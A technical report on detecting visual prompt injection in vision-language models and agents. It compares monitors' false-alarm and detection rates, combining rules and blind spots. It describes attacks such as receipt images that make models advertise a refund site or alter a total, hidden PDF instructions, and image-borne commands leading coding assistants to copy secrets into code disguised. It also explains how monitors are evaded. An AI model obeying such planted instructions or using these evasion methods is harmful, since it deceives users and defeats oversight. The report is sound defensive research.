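For each query, the operator stores the question, the answer and an image fingerprint that changes little under resizing or recompression. It then groups the records by fingerprint and looks for groups where the questions differ but the answers match. If one user asks what breed a dog is, another asks where the photograph was taken, and a third asks for a funny caption, three identical replies are hard to explain without an injection. In tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues with no defence in place, universal perturbations aimed at a specific string produced it every time, so even exact matching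 would have found the repetition.

Matching answers are much weaker evidence of an injected instruction when the questions have the same correct answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example in which one altered image made LLaVA name Vint Cerf both as the inventor of the World Wide Web and as its "father". Both answers were wrong, since Tim Berners-Lee invented it, but two correct answers would also have matched. Popular pictures cause false alarms for a similar reason. If thousands of people upload the same joke and ask what it says, they should all get the same reply.

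Photographs of receipts need a different grouping, because each customer photographs a different piece of paper and the fingerprints won't match. What the answers share is the refund site. The operator can count how often each domain appears in answers and compare the count with its usual rate. If a domain normally appears $\lambda$ times a day and the appearances are independent, the chance of at least $m$ appearances in one day is

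$$\Pr[N\ge m]=1-\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For a domain that appears once every two days, $\lambda=0.5$, and the chance of five or more appearances in a day is about 0.02%. An operator who tracks 100,000 domains at that rate would get about 17 alarms a day by chance, so the threshold should be higher. The rule would also flag a survey address that a restaurant chain had just begun printing on its receipts, so someone has to look at the site to tell a survey from a fraud.

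This comparison can't protect the first victims, because the pattern appears only after several people have received the hijacked answer. It also fails against an injection made for one person. VMA computes each image for a particular prompt, so there may never be a second user to compare. The operator also has to keep records of what people upload and ask, which some users would reasonably object to. A small business that uses someone else's model sees only its own customers' traffic. As with perplexity, no one seems to have published a test of this method against visual injections.

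### The four receipt results

A harm classifier would probably pass all four hijacked results. The other columns assume that the operator has the rules described above, and that the planted line appears on many customers' receipts:

| Result | Harm classifier | Rules about form | Comparison across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Advertisement, no total | Passes, unless it knows the site is a scam | Flags the address and the missing amount | Flags the repeated domain |
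| (b) Correct total, then the address | Passes, for the same reason | Flags the address | Flags the repeated domain |
| (c) 32.40 instead of 23.40 | Passes | Pass | Passes |
| (d) Agent opens the refund site | Passes | Flag a rare tool call and an unfamiliar domain | Flags the repeated domain |

Perplexity doesn't help detect (a) or (b) because the advertisement is fluent, so the result depends on the address rule. An attacker could avoid that rule by having the model recommend a search for the company's name instead of giving an address. These rules would still catch (a) because the amount is missing, but they would miss (b). In (d), the harm classifier has no category for opening an ordinary web page. Llama Guard 4's category for tools covers attempts to abuse programs that run code, and Meta restricts that category to text.

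A service with a narrow purpose can protect itself better by restricting the output's form in advance. An expense application that needs only a total can accept a number with two decimal places and reject everything else. The advertisement then can't reach the user in (a) or (b), and (d) can't arise if the application has no browser. However, the model can no longer explain that the receipt is torn or shows two totals, unless the designer provides a code for such cases. The restriction gives no protection in (c), since 32.40 is a number with two decimal places.

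## False alarms: how they are measured and what they cost

Every check described so far also flags some answers that no attacker has touched. Because real traffic is mostly clean, these false alarms can far outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean cases. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its flags would be correct. Now suppose an agent reads a million screens and one in 10,000 carries an injection. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 49,995 clean screens, so only about 0.18% of its flags are correct.

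If a share $\pi$ of cases are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table gives this share for a detection rate of 90%:

| False-alarm rate | One attack in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 8.3% | 0.89% |
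| 0.1% | 90.1% | 47.4% | 8.3% |

When attacks are this rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. In the top right cell, catching every attack would raise that share only to 0.20%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 33,000 clean cases with no alarms. The largest clean set in the tests below has 9,175.

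Output monitors look for hijacked answers, which are even rarer than attacked images because many attacks fail. In *Repeat-After-Me*, plain written instructions led GPT-5.5 to make the attacker's tool call in 9% of cases. At that rate, if one image in 10,000 is attacked, about one answer in 111,000 is hijacked. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in 6,200 would point to a hijacked answer.

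### Measured rates on screenshots

Most of the published false-alarm rates for visual injection come from detectors that judge the image. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,022 attacked and 948 clean images of the kind a web agent handles. The attacked images include pop-ups, forum posts, emails and forms with planted text, as well as product photographs and whole pages with adversarial noise. The clean set has 226 pictures from web pages and 722 screenshots.

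| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked whether the image is malicious | 38.13% | 0.21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, asked the same | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained as a detector | 20.82% | 9.28% |
| Classifier on CLIP vectors | 2.87% | 0.32% |
| JailGuard | 6.78% | 4.54% |

GPT-4o detected 38% of the attacks overall, including about 81% of those that put readable text on the screen but under 1% of the perturbations, which make up just over half of the set. It flagged two of the 948 clean images, both screenshots, so its true false-alarm rate for images like these could be as high as 0.76%. LLaVA without training raised no false alarms because it never flagged anything.

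JailGuard is the only one of the five that compares a model's answers, so its figures are the most relevant here. It flagged attacked images barely more often than clean ones, although it had detected 88.25% of attacks in its own test. (The text of *WAInjectBench* calls JailGuard's false-alarm rate the highest, but the results show about twice as many false alarms for the trained LLaVA. JailGuard's rate was highest only on the pictures taken from web pages.) The low detection rate may be partly due to the test setup. Liu and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 describe each image, but the attacks had been aimed at other models. Many of them presumably didn't affect MiniGPT-4's descriptions, so there was no hijacked answer to detect. This doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, since a clean image is clean for every model.

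*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also ran JailGuard on clean images from the same benchmark and got an average false-alarm rate of 28%. The rate was 54% on pictures from web pages, compared with 3.10% in the original study, and 2% on screenshots, compared with 4.99%. *SnapGuard* doesn't explain the differences. JailGuard alters images at random, and both studies had to set it up for a purpose its designers hadn't planned for, so small choices in the setup may change the rate a great deal. An operator therefore can't rely on either study's figures.

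SnapGuard is a fast detector that runs without a large model. One part measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot, because injected pages tend to look unusually smooth. Another part runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text. It then looks for phrases such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link. Du and colleagues set the smoothness threshold so that at most 5% of clean images would fall below it.

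That 5% covers only one of the detector's two parts. The whole detector flagged 4% of the clean pictures and 14% of the clean screenshots, and it detected 66% of attacks on average. The reported false-alarm rate of 9% is the simple average of the rates for pictures and screenshots. Because the set contains three times as many screenshots as pictures, the detector actually flagged about 12% of all clean images. The 14% rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads only screenshots.

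### What counts as a clean image

A false-alarm rate can be low because the clean images were easy. In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) asked three general models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, to reason about whether an image contained an injection, and none flagged any of 1,072 clean images. Of those images, 1,000 are photographs of yoga poses, chosen because safety filters often misjudge unusual postures. This makes them a reasonable test for a filter that looks for nudity or violence, but a poor one for an injection detector, since yoga photographs seldom contain instructions. The other 72 images came from a collection made for prompt-injection classifiers, and zero alarms on 72 images is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4%.

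The same study suggests that harder material might cause more false alarms. On 120 clean pieces of text, two of the three models raised 30 false alarms each (25%). Li and Li also report that SnapGuard flagged every clean image, but they tested their own version of its visual part. The original flags images with too little variation, while theirs, by their account, flags images with too much.

A better clean set would differ from the attacked one only in the injection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built such pairs, mostly from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They kept each injection word for word, rewrote the rest of the page to remove private details, and made a second copy without the injection. The clean copy therefore keeps the buttons, menus and help text that a careless detector might mistake for an attack. They tested four general models and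 a small detector trained on other pairs from the collection, using full-page screenshots. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy, on the assumption that each detector judged equal numbers of attacked and clean pages:

| Detector | F1 | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained) | 93.32 | 6.08% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.70 | 28.08% | 83% |
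| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.81 | 33.83% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.53 | 6.72% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 34.46 | 12.47% | 23% |

GPT-5.4 nano has nearly the same false-alarm rate as the trained detector, but it misses three quarters of the attacks. Its false-alarm rate is low mostly because it seldom flags anything.

These are small or older models. Chen and colleagues tested stronger models on only the text of the pages. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 21% to 28%, although the researchers had used the same model to check the pages while building the collection. A false-alarm rate evidently depends on both the model and its instructions, so it has to be measured again when the prompt changes.

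Claude Fable 5.1 declined to judge 25% to 30% of the pages, so its false-alarm rate depends on whether refusals count as flags. It flagged 7% to 9% of the clean pages it did judge, but the rate rises to between 20% and 24% if refusals are included. The higher figure is the right one for a service that holds an action until the monitor approves it.

The trained detector may also owe some of its lead to training on pages similar to those in the test. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BrowseSafe, the detector's predecessor, on a different collection. BrowseSafe raised no false alarms but detected only 19.40% of the attacks. Some of the attacks appeared only in the screenshot, which BrowseSafe doesn't read, so this is an unfair test of the new screenshot detector. But it shows that a detector with good rates on one collection can have very different rates on another.

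### From screenshots to answers

All of these detectors except JailGuard are input filters. Their false alarms come from what is on the screen, such as a form that tells people to press Submit or an article about prompt injection. Neither page should trigger an output monitor if the agent answers the user's question correctly. Output monitors raise false alarms for other reasons, such as a hallucinated detail or a link that the user wanted. The 6.08% measured on screenshots therefore can't be used to estimate how often an output monitor would flag an honest user.

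The lessons about clean sets also apply to output monitors, but they are harder to follow. The tester needs realistic questions as well as realistic images, because for the same clean receipt, "What is the total?" can produce an answer that passes while "Where can I complain?" can produce one that triggers a rule about web addresses. The tester also needs to use the model that will be deployed, since a new version may hallucinate less or phrase its answers differently, which would change the false-alarm rate.

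Testers must state whether a flag on a failed attack counts as a false alarm, because the image was attacked but the model still gave a good answer.

False-alarm rates measured on outputs are scarce. JailGuard's range from 4.54% to 28% in the tests above, and its rate was 20.7% in its own. *AVERT* flagged 5.2% of clean answers on its development data. None of these figures comes from a live service, where people send badly lit photos and incomplete questions.

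### How common injections are

The rate of one in 10,000 used above was an assumption, and nobody seems to have published the true rate. The best-known large-scale search for injections is Google's scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether each match was suspicious in context, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, largely because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. The rest included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

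Google gives no count, so the 32% rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's scan with one by the security company Forcepoint, which found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects organised tooling.

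Even an exact count of pages with injections would not show how often agents encounter them. An archive counts each page once, but agents open some pages thousands of times and most pages never. Suppose that 1,000 pages out of two billion carry an injection, or one in two million. If one of them is a popular product listing that accounts for 10,000 of the 10 million pages agents open in a day, agents encounter that injection in one of every 1,000 page visits. An attacker who wants results will choose that kind of page. The archive also leaves out most social media, everything behind a login, including email, and photographs that users take themselves. Google searched the pages' text, so it would have missed instructions that appear only in images. Some of the injections it did find are invisible on the rendered page and would never reach an agent that works from screenshots.

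Chen and colleagues' data are closer to what an agent encounters, because they come from an agent's actual traffic over almost 13 months. They collected pages that the agent's own detector had flagged, along with a daily sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases. After they removed duplicates, 1,092,957 pages remained, and three strong models, each asked twice, judged that 58,036 (5.3%) contained a real injection. The detector had flagged about 603,000 of the pages before duplicates were removed. Even if every confirmed injection was among those, at most about 11% of the pages it flagged were real attacks by this standard. This is direct evidence that false alarms outnumber real ones in use. But the researchers don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the share of all pages it read that carried an injection is unknown.

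### Alarms over a long task

An agent processes a new screen at every step, so even a small false-alarm rate adds up over a task. If the monitor flags 5% of clean steps, independently of one another, a clean task of 50 steps has a $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, chance of finishing without an alarm. False alarms stop the other 92% at least once. To bring that share down to 10%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.21%.

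False alarms are probably not independent, because consecutive screens often show the same site. A monitor that is triggered by a banner at the top of a shop's pages will raise an alarm at every step in that shop and perhaps nowhere else. The alarms then fall on fewer tasks than independent alarms would at the same average rate.

Cao and colleagues measured both the alarms per step and the tasks lost. They ran agents on 802 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites with no attacks, alongside guard models that inspect each page and screenshot. With GPT-4o as the agent, the tasks took 7,605 steps, or about 9.5 each. The middle column is a calculation that assumes independent alarms and tasks of equal length:

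| Guard | False alarms per step | Tasks with an alarm, calculated | Reported loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 13.12% | 74% | 7.88% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 7.17% | 51% | 5.91% |
| WARD-0.8B | 0.26% | 2.4% | 0.37% |
| WARD-2B | 0.25% | 2.3% | 0.25% |

The loss is far smaller than the calculation suggests. If alarms cluster in the same tasks, that would explain part of the gap. The reported loss also appears to be a share of all tasks, including those the agent would have failed anyway, where a false alarm can't add to the loss. If so, false alarms can cause a larger loss when the agent is better. WebAgentGuard-4B raised fewer alarms per step when the agent was Gemini 3 Flash (5.05%), but the loss in completed tasks was greater (9.00%).

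WARD's false alarm rate of about 0.25% is the only one in the table that would suit long tasks. If the alarms were independent, WARD would still interrupt about 12% of 50-step tasks.

### What each response costs

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after one. Suppose a false alarm costs $K$ and a real one prevents harm worth $B$. If a share $q$ of alarms are real, responding to them is worthwhile when

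$$q\,B > (1-q)\,K$$

At one attack in 10,000, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, there are about 556 false alarms for each real one. A caught attack must therefore save more than 556 times what a false alarm costs. The costs in the table are invented:

| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Harm that a real alarm must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the answer | $0.01 | $5.56 |
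| Ask the user | $0.10 | $56 |
| Block the action | $1 | $556 |
| Stop the session | $5 | $2,778 |

Regenerating an answer usually delays the user by only a few seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 5% might go unnoticed when the question is about a receipt. The table makes regeneration look slightly better than it is, because the second answer can be worse than the first or repeat the attacker's text.

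Asking the user a question interrupts them only briefly, but the harm from false alarms grows as they accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a 50-step task would produce 2.5 needless questions on average, and users who have started to approve without reading get no protection from the next question. A specific question, such as "This receipt links to a refund site. Open it?", should stay effective longer than a general warning because it gives the user something to decide.

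A false alarm that blocks an action can leave a bill unpaid. Stopping the whole session also discards the earlier steps and may leave a job half done, with a flight booked but no hotel. Stopping the session makes sense only if the monitor raises very few false alarms or if the action could do great harm, such as transferring the user's savings.

An operator can also respond differently to different scores. In the invented test from the start of the report, a threshold of 0.5 gave 5% false alarms and a threshold of 0.8 gave 1%. The system could generate a new answer when a score falls between the two, and check with the user when it is above 0.8. The operator could reserve blocking for the few tools that move money or data.

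Some operators would rather have people review the alarms. At the rates above, a million screens would produce 50,085 alarms. At one minute each, reviewers would spend about 835 hours to find 90 attacks, or more than nine hours per attack.

### When any one of several monitors can raise the alarm

Since each check misses some attacks, an operator may want to run several and respond when any of them fires. For monitors with detection rates $d_i$ and false-alarm rates $f_i$ that err independently, the combined rates are

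$$D_{\text{any}}=1-\prod_i(1-d_i), \qquad F_{\text{any}}=1-\prod_i(1-f_i)$$

If three monitors each detect 60% of attacks and flag 2% of clean cases, raising an alarm when any one of them does would detect 93.6% of attacks and flag 5.9% of clean cases. Requiring two of the three to agree would detect 64.8% of attacks and flag 0.12% of clean cases, which is better than a single monitor on both measures. That improvement depends heavily on the monitors' results being independent of one another.

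Liu and colleagues tried both rules with their five image detectors. The last column assumes one attack in 10,000 images:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 38.13% | 0.21% | 1.8% |
| Any of the five | 49.75% | 13.82% | 0.04% |
| Majority of the five | 1.24% | 0% | No false alarms in the test |

The four weaker detectors added about 12 percentage points of detection and nearly 14 points of false alarms. If the five detectors had erred independently, the formula would predict 13.9% false alarms, almost exactly the measured rate, and 55.6% detection, somewhat more than the measured rate. The detectors thus caught some of the same attacks but raised false alarms on different clean images, which is the worse combination for this rule. The majority rule did badly because usually no other detector flagged the attacks that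 GPT-4o caught.

SnapGuard shows the same effect within one detector. With its text check alone, it detected 49% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images on average. Adding the check for smoothness raised the two rates to 66% and 9%.

Reports on combined detectors sometimes give only the gain in detection. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B detected at most 73.70% of attacks from any single text version of a page, but 87.68% when a flag on any of three versions counted. They don't give the false-alarm rate for the combination. With the worst of the three versions alone, the model flagged 34.95% of clean pages, so the combined rate must be at least that high.

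Splitting the input into parts and checking each one raises the false alarm rate, just as adding monitors does. *WAInjectBench* calculates this effect for a combined text detector that flags 2.48% of clean comments. With an average of 6.7 comments per page, and assuming independent errors, about 15.5% of clean pages would contain at least one flagged comment. A monitor that checks an answer claim by claim has the same problem, and false alarms are most likely on long answers.

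Five independent output checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would together flag 22.6% of clean answers. To keep the total at 5%, each check could flag only about 1%, and the higher thresholds would make the checks miss more attacks. In practice the checks would share some errors. A blurred photograph of a receipt, for example, may make the model misread the total and also give different totals for altered copies, which would set off both the agreement check and the stability check. Shared errors keep the combined false-alarm rate below 22.6%, but they also make two simultaneous alarms weaker evidence of an attack than two independent alarms would be.

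## Injected answers that monitors miss

Lowering a monitor's threshold usually catches more attacks at the price of more false alarms. For some hijacked answers, though, the extra false alarms buy almost nothing. A blind spot is a class of hijacked answers that a check cannot separate from clean ones at any useful threshold, meaning any threshold whose false-alarm rate the operator can accept. Let $d_H(\tau)$ be the share of class $H$ that the check flags at threshold $\tau$, $f(\tau)$ its false-alarm rate, and $f_{\max}$ the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Then $H$ is a blind spot if

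$$d_H(\tau)\approx f(\tau)\quad\text{for every }\tau\text{ with }f(\tau)\le f_{\max}$$

An ordinary miss is a hijacked answer that gets through even though the check usually catches that kind. Suppose, using invented rates, that a check flags 5% of clean answers, 90% of advertisements for the refund site and 6% of altered totals. The advertisements that get through are ordinary misses, and a lower threshold would catch some of them. But if that threshold flagged 20% of clean answers, it would flag only about 20% of altered totals, which is no better than flagging one answer in five at random.

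A check can have a high overall detection rate and still miss most attacks of one kind. On a test set with 950 advertisements and 50 altered totals, this check would detect 85.8% of the hijacked answers, but it would detect only 6% if the attacker altered nothing but totals.

### Nearly correct answers

An altered total comes from a near-target injection, which aims for a result that is almost right. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, measured how often language models produce such results. Their benchmark, NTBench, uses tasks from ten language datasets and two agent benchmarks. They built and ran the attacks in four steps:

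1. They obtained a correct answer or tool call for each task.
2. A language model wrote altered versions that kept much of the original, each with an instruction meant to produce it. Incorrect targets contain an error, while harmful targets contain something like a private detail or dangerous advice.
3. They discarded altered versions that would still have been acceptable.
4. They inserted each remaining instruction into the document or tool result that the model had to read. An attack succeeded if the specified change appeared in the attacked run but not in a run without the injection.

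The comparison attacks come from existing benchmarks and have fixed targets, such as a phishing link or a fake error message. In one banking task, the user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50.0. The fixed-target attack tries to change the user's password, while the incorrect target moves the payment date by one day and the harmful target raises the amount to 51.0.

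Every attack type had three attempts per sample. The table gives the share of language-task samples on which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Model | Fixed targets | Incorrect targets | Harmful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
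| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Compared with fixed targets, success rose by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for incorrect targets and by 1.7 to 17.3 points for harmful ones. Meta-SecAlign-70B had specific training to resist prompt injection, and it still went from 3.2% to 36.7% and 18.4%. On every model, a single attempt at an incorrect target succeeded more often than three attempts at fixed ones. On agents, incorrect targets succeeded at 7.5% to 32.4% of the injection points in AgentDojo and 16.5% to 43.4% in AgentDyn, compared with at most 6.3% for fixed targets. (The agent figures are harder to compare, because fixed-target attacks had a different success check.)

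Some of the gap may come from how well the instructions fit the documents. Gong and colleagues had the near-target instructions written for each task, with the correct answer in view, but drew the fixed ones at random from a pool, so a question about the adrenal gland could come with a request to log in at an unrelated website. Tailoring the instruction this way is realistic for the receipt, since someone padding an expense claim has the receipt and can guess that the question will be about the total.

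A smaller problem is that some of the "incorrect" targets were acceptable answers. Three experts reviewed a sample and confirmed an error in 91.3% of the sampled targets for language tasks. Even if every attempt with the other targets had succeeded, about 7% of single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol would still have produced a real error, compared with 0.1% for fixed targets.

### What follows for a total of 32.40

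NTBench tests text and measures models, not monitors. It can't show how often a monitor would miss an altered total, and its success rates may be too high for instructions in images, which models tend to follow less often. It does show that a model which ignores a request to advertise the refund site may still give the total as 32.40. Whether a monitor could catch that answer depends on what the monitor receives:

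1. Suppose it receives only the question and the answer, "The total is 32.40".
2. Another customer has an honest receipt for 32.40 and asks the same question. The monitor receives exactly the same words.
3. The same input gets the same score, so any threshold that flags the hijacked answer also flags the honest one.
4. Over many receipts, the monitor can only exploit differences between how often each answer occurs among hijacked cases and how often it occurs among clean ones.

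A standard result in statistics limits what such a monitor can achieve. If $p_H(A)$ is the share of hijacked cases in which the answer is $A$, and $p_{\text{clean}}(A)$ is the share of clean cases, then for every possible monitor of this kind

$$d_H-f\;\le\;\frac12\sum_A\big|p_H(A)-p_{\text{clean}}(A)\big|$$

If altered totals are distributed much like ordinary ones, the right side might be 0.05. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate could then detect at most 10% of them, however capable its model. An attacker who changed 23.40 to 2,340 would be easier to catch, because café receipts are rarely that large.

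In NTBench, Gong and colleagues compared the log-probability that Meta-SecAlign assigned to each target with the log-probability it assigned to the correct answer. The median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect targets than for fixed ones, depending on the type of task. A monitor that looks for improbable answers would therefore have a weaker signal for detecting incorrect targets.

The argument applies only to the monitor's current inputs, so the solution is to add an independent reading of the image, which would show that this receipt says 23.40. An OCR program can provide that reading, as in claim checking. The program's errors mostly cause false alarms. If it misread 2% of totals, the VLM misread 1%, and they rarely made the same mistake, a monitor that flags every disagreement would flag about 3% of clean answers. It would miss the altered total only if the program misread 23.40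 as exactly 32.40.

An independent reading helps less when an answer misleads by omission. In one NTBench task, the user asks for the common symptoms of COVID-19, and the document lists coughing, fever and loss of smell, with breathing difficulties in severe cases. The injected instruction is to report only the severe symptom. The resulting answer, that the severe-case symptom is breathing difficulties, is true and fully supported by the document, so it would pass a check of each claim. To notice the omission, the second reader would have to answer the user's question itself and compare the two answers.

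An addition can also be correct and on topic. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz given to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex. Both also solved a sixth problem, which was in the PDF's text but invisible on the page. Their algebra was right, and the user had asked for worked answers. Comparing the output with the page as displayed would show that the sixth answer had no matching problem. The same comparison wouldn't expose the refund site's address on the receipt, because that address is visibly printed.

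Finally, someone padding an expense claim may not need an injection at all. They could change the printed total to 32.40, and the model, the OCR program and a human reader would all read the same figure. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences on text. They report that when the injected task matches the user's task, the attack can reduce to disinformation, and many defences stop working. Searching for commands can't help if the attacker only needs to supply a false fact. Detecting the change requires evidence from outside the image, such as the card payment that goes with the receipt.

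### When the monitor reads the same image

A second VLM used as an independent reader can judge claims that OCR can't, but it also receives the image that misled the protected model. Any instruction planted in the image therefore reaches both models, as it did in the oncology study.

Perturbations can also mislead a monitor, as they did with Meta's harm classifier. Chi and colleagues computed those perturbations against the classifier itself, so their result does not show whether noise aimed at the protected model would also affect its monitor.

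The nearest evidence comes from *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026). Schlarmann and Hein computed faint noise using full access to the weights of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and report that the attack also worked on fine-tuned versions of those models. The same noise could therefore affect a monitor fine-tuned from the model it protects. This evidence is only suggestive, because the noise was meant to force a recommendation, such as a phone or a stock, and a monitor has to produce a verdict. An affected monitor could give a false recommendation when asked for one and still judge another model's answer correctly.

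Keeping the image away from the monitor removes this risk, but the monitor then lacks the evidence it needs to catch the injected answer, 32.40. OCR is a compromise, since it passes on the text and discards the noise. But if a language model reads the OCR output, it also reads the planted line. It is safer to pass on only the relevant field, here the number beside "total", and compare it with the model's answer by a fixed rule.

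OCR can also miss some text. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports a claim by the security company DeepKeep that commercial models followed instructions in near-white or distorted text that OCR failed to extract. OCR can still be used to check a clearly printed total, but a monitor that relies on it to trace an action back to words on the page would miss such instructions.

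### Monitors that miss the same attacks

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of hijacked answers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing except its false alarms. For two monitors with the same miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

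With $m=0.1$, this gives 1% at $\rho=0$, 5.5% at $\rho=0.5$ and 10% at $\rho=1$. A correlation of 0.5 thus removes half the benefit of independence.

A shared blind spot produces this kind of correlation. Suppose 5% of hijacked answers are altered totals that no monitor in the set can detect, and each monitor independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. One monitor then misses about 10% of hijacked answers, two together miss about 5.3%, and three miss about 5.0%. Adding more monitors of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 5%.

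There is reason to expect monitors built on large models to make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. If that trend holds, replacing two weak monitors with two strong ones would lower each monitor's miss rate but could make the remaining misses overlap more.

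Neither result gives a value for $\rho$ that an operator could use here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Two monitors that both pass a hijacked answer have always made the same mistake, because there is only one wrong verdict. The operator needs to know how often both monitors are wrong together, and can only find out by running them on the same hijacked answers and counting the cases that neither flags.

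Monitors that use different evidence should miss fewer of the same injected answers. An OCR comparison and a judge that reads only the user's request will probably fail on different cases, while two VLMs from one developer may share training data, a vision encoder and a vulnerability to the same injected text. But different evidence helps only if at least one monitor has access to the missing fact. If none of five different checks reads the total off the receipt, all five would pass an injected total of 32.40.

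### Instructions that take effect later

Most tests plant an instruction, ask a question and examine the answer. They miss an instruction that takes effect later, and a monitor that works the same way might miss it too. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a July demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. A proposed change to a software project included a PNG image containing instructions for AI coding assistants. Nothing bad happened when the change arrived, but during a later, ordinary task, the assistant followed the instructions, read sensitive files and wrote secrets from them into the code in disguised form.

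When a coding assistant loads an image containing injected instructions, an output monitor has nothing to detect, because the assistant hasn't yet done anything wrong. By the time the assistant follows them, the developer may be asking for a routine change unrelated to the image. Checks that compare an answer with an image, or with answers to altered copies of it, then have no image to use unless the system records which files the assistant has loaded. A monitor could still, in principle, judge whether the action serves the task, since a routine change doesn't require copying passwords into the code. A rule that searches for readable copies of known secrets could miss disguised copies.

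Because of the delay, results also depend on the software around the model, which decides what the assistant loads and trusts. According to Malwarebytes, Claude Sonnet recorded the secrets in two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tried there. A monitor's detection rate in one of these tools may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in the others.

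A delay can also occur within one conversation. Schlarmann and Hein's altered images left answers to unrelated questions normal, and the forced recommendation appeared only when the user raised the chosen topic, in some cases after more than 25 other turns. A monitor that checked only the first answer after the upload would correctly pass it and miss the later recommendation.

The late answer is also hard to catch. If the user asks which stock to buy and the model names one, the answer fits the request and would be an unlikely reply to a question about the capital of France. But the question doesn't need the picture, so a monitor could remove the picture and ask again. If the recommendation disappears, the picture probably caused it. This wouldn't help with the receipt, where the correct answer also depends on the picture.

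### Restricting what the agent may do

Tests against attackers who don't know about a monitor overstate its protection. *AVERT* showed this for images by testing informed attackers, and Geng and colleagues showed it for text with an adaptive attack. Limiting what the agent can do avoids this weakness. If the agent that reads receipts has no browser, it can't open the refund site, no matter how the instruction got in or how well the attacker knows the system.

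Restrictions also avoid the problem of rare attacks and frequent false alarms, because nobody has to decide which cases are suspicious. They limit the damage when everything else fails. If an agent can pay up to 10,000 and a monitor catches 90% of hijacked payments, an attacker who always asks for the maximum gets 1,000 per hijacking on average. With a limit of 100 and no monitor, the attacker gets at most 100. Malwarebytes attributes the coding attack to the tool and its permissions more than to the model, and lists restricting access to secrets among the most important defences. An assistant that can't read a password file can't copy it, even if the injected instruction takes effect a month later.

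Gong and colleagues describe two more elaborate designs for text agents that restrict actions case by case. CaMeL separates program control from untrusted data and limits where information may flow, while Progent checks each tool call against written privilege rules. Such rules can be narrower than simply giving an agent a browser or withholding one.

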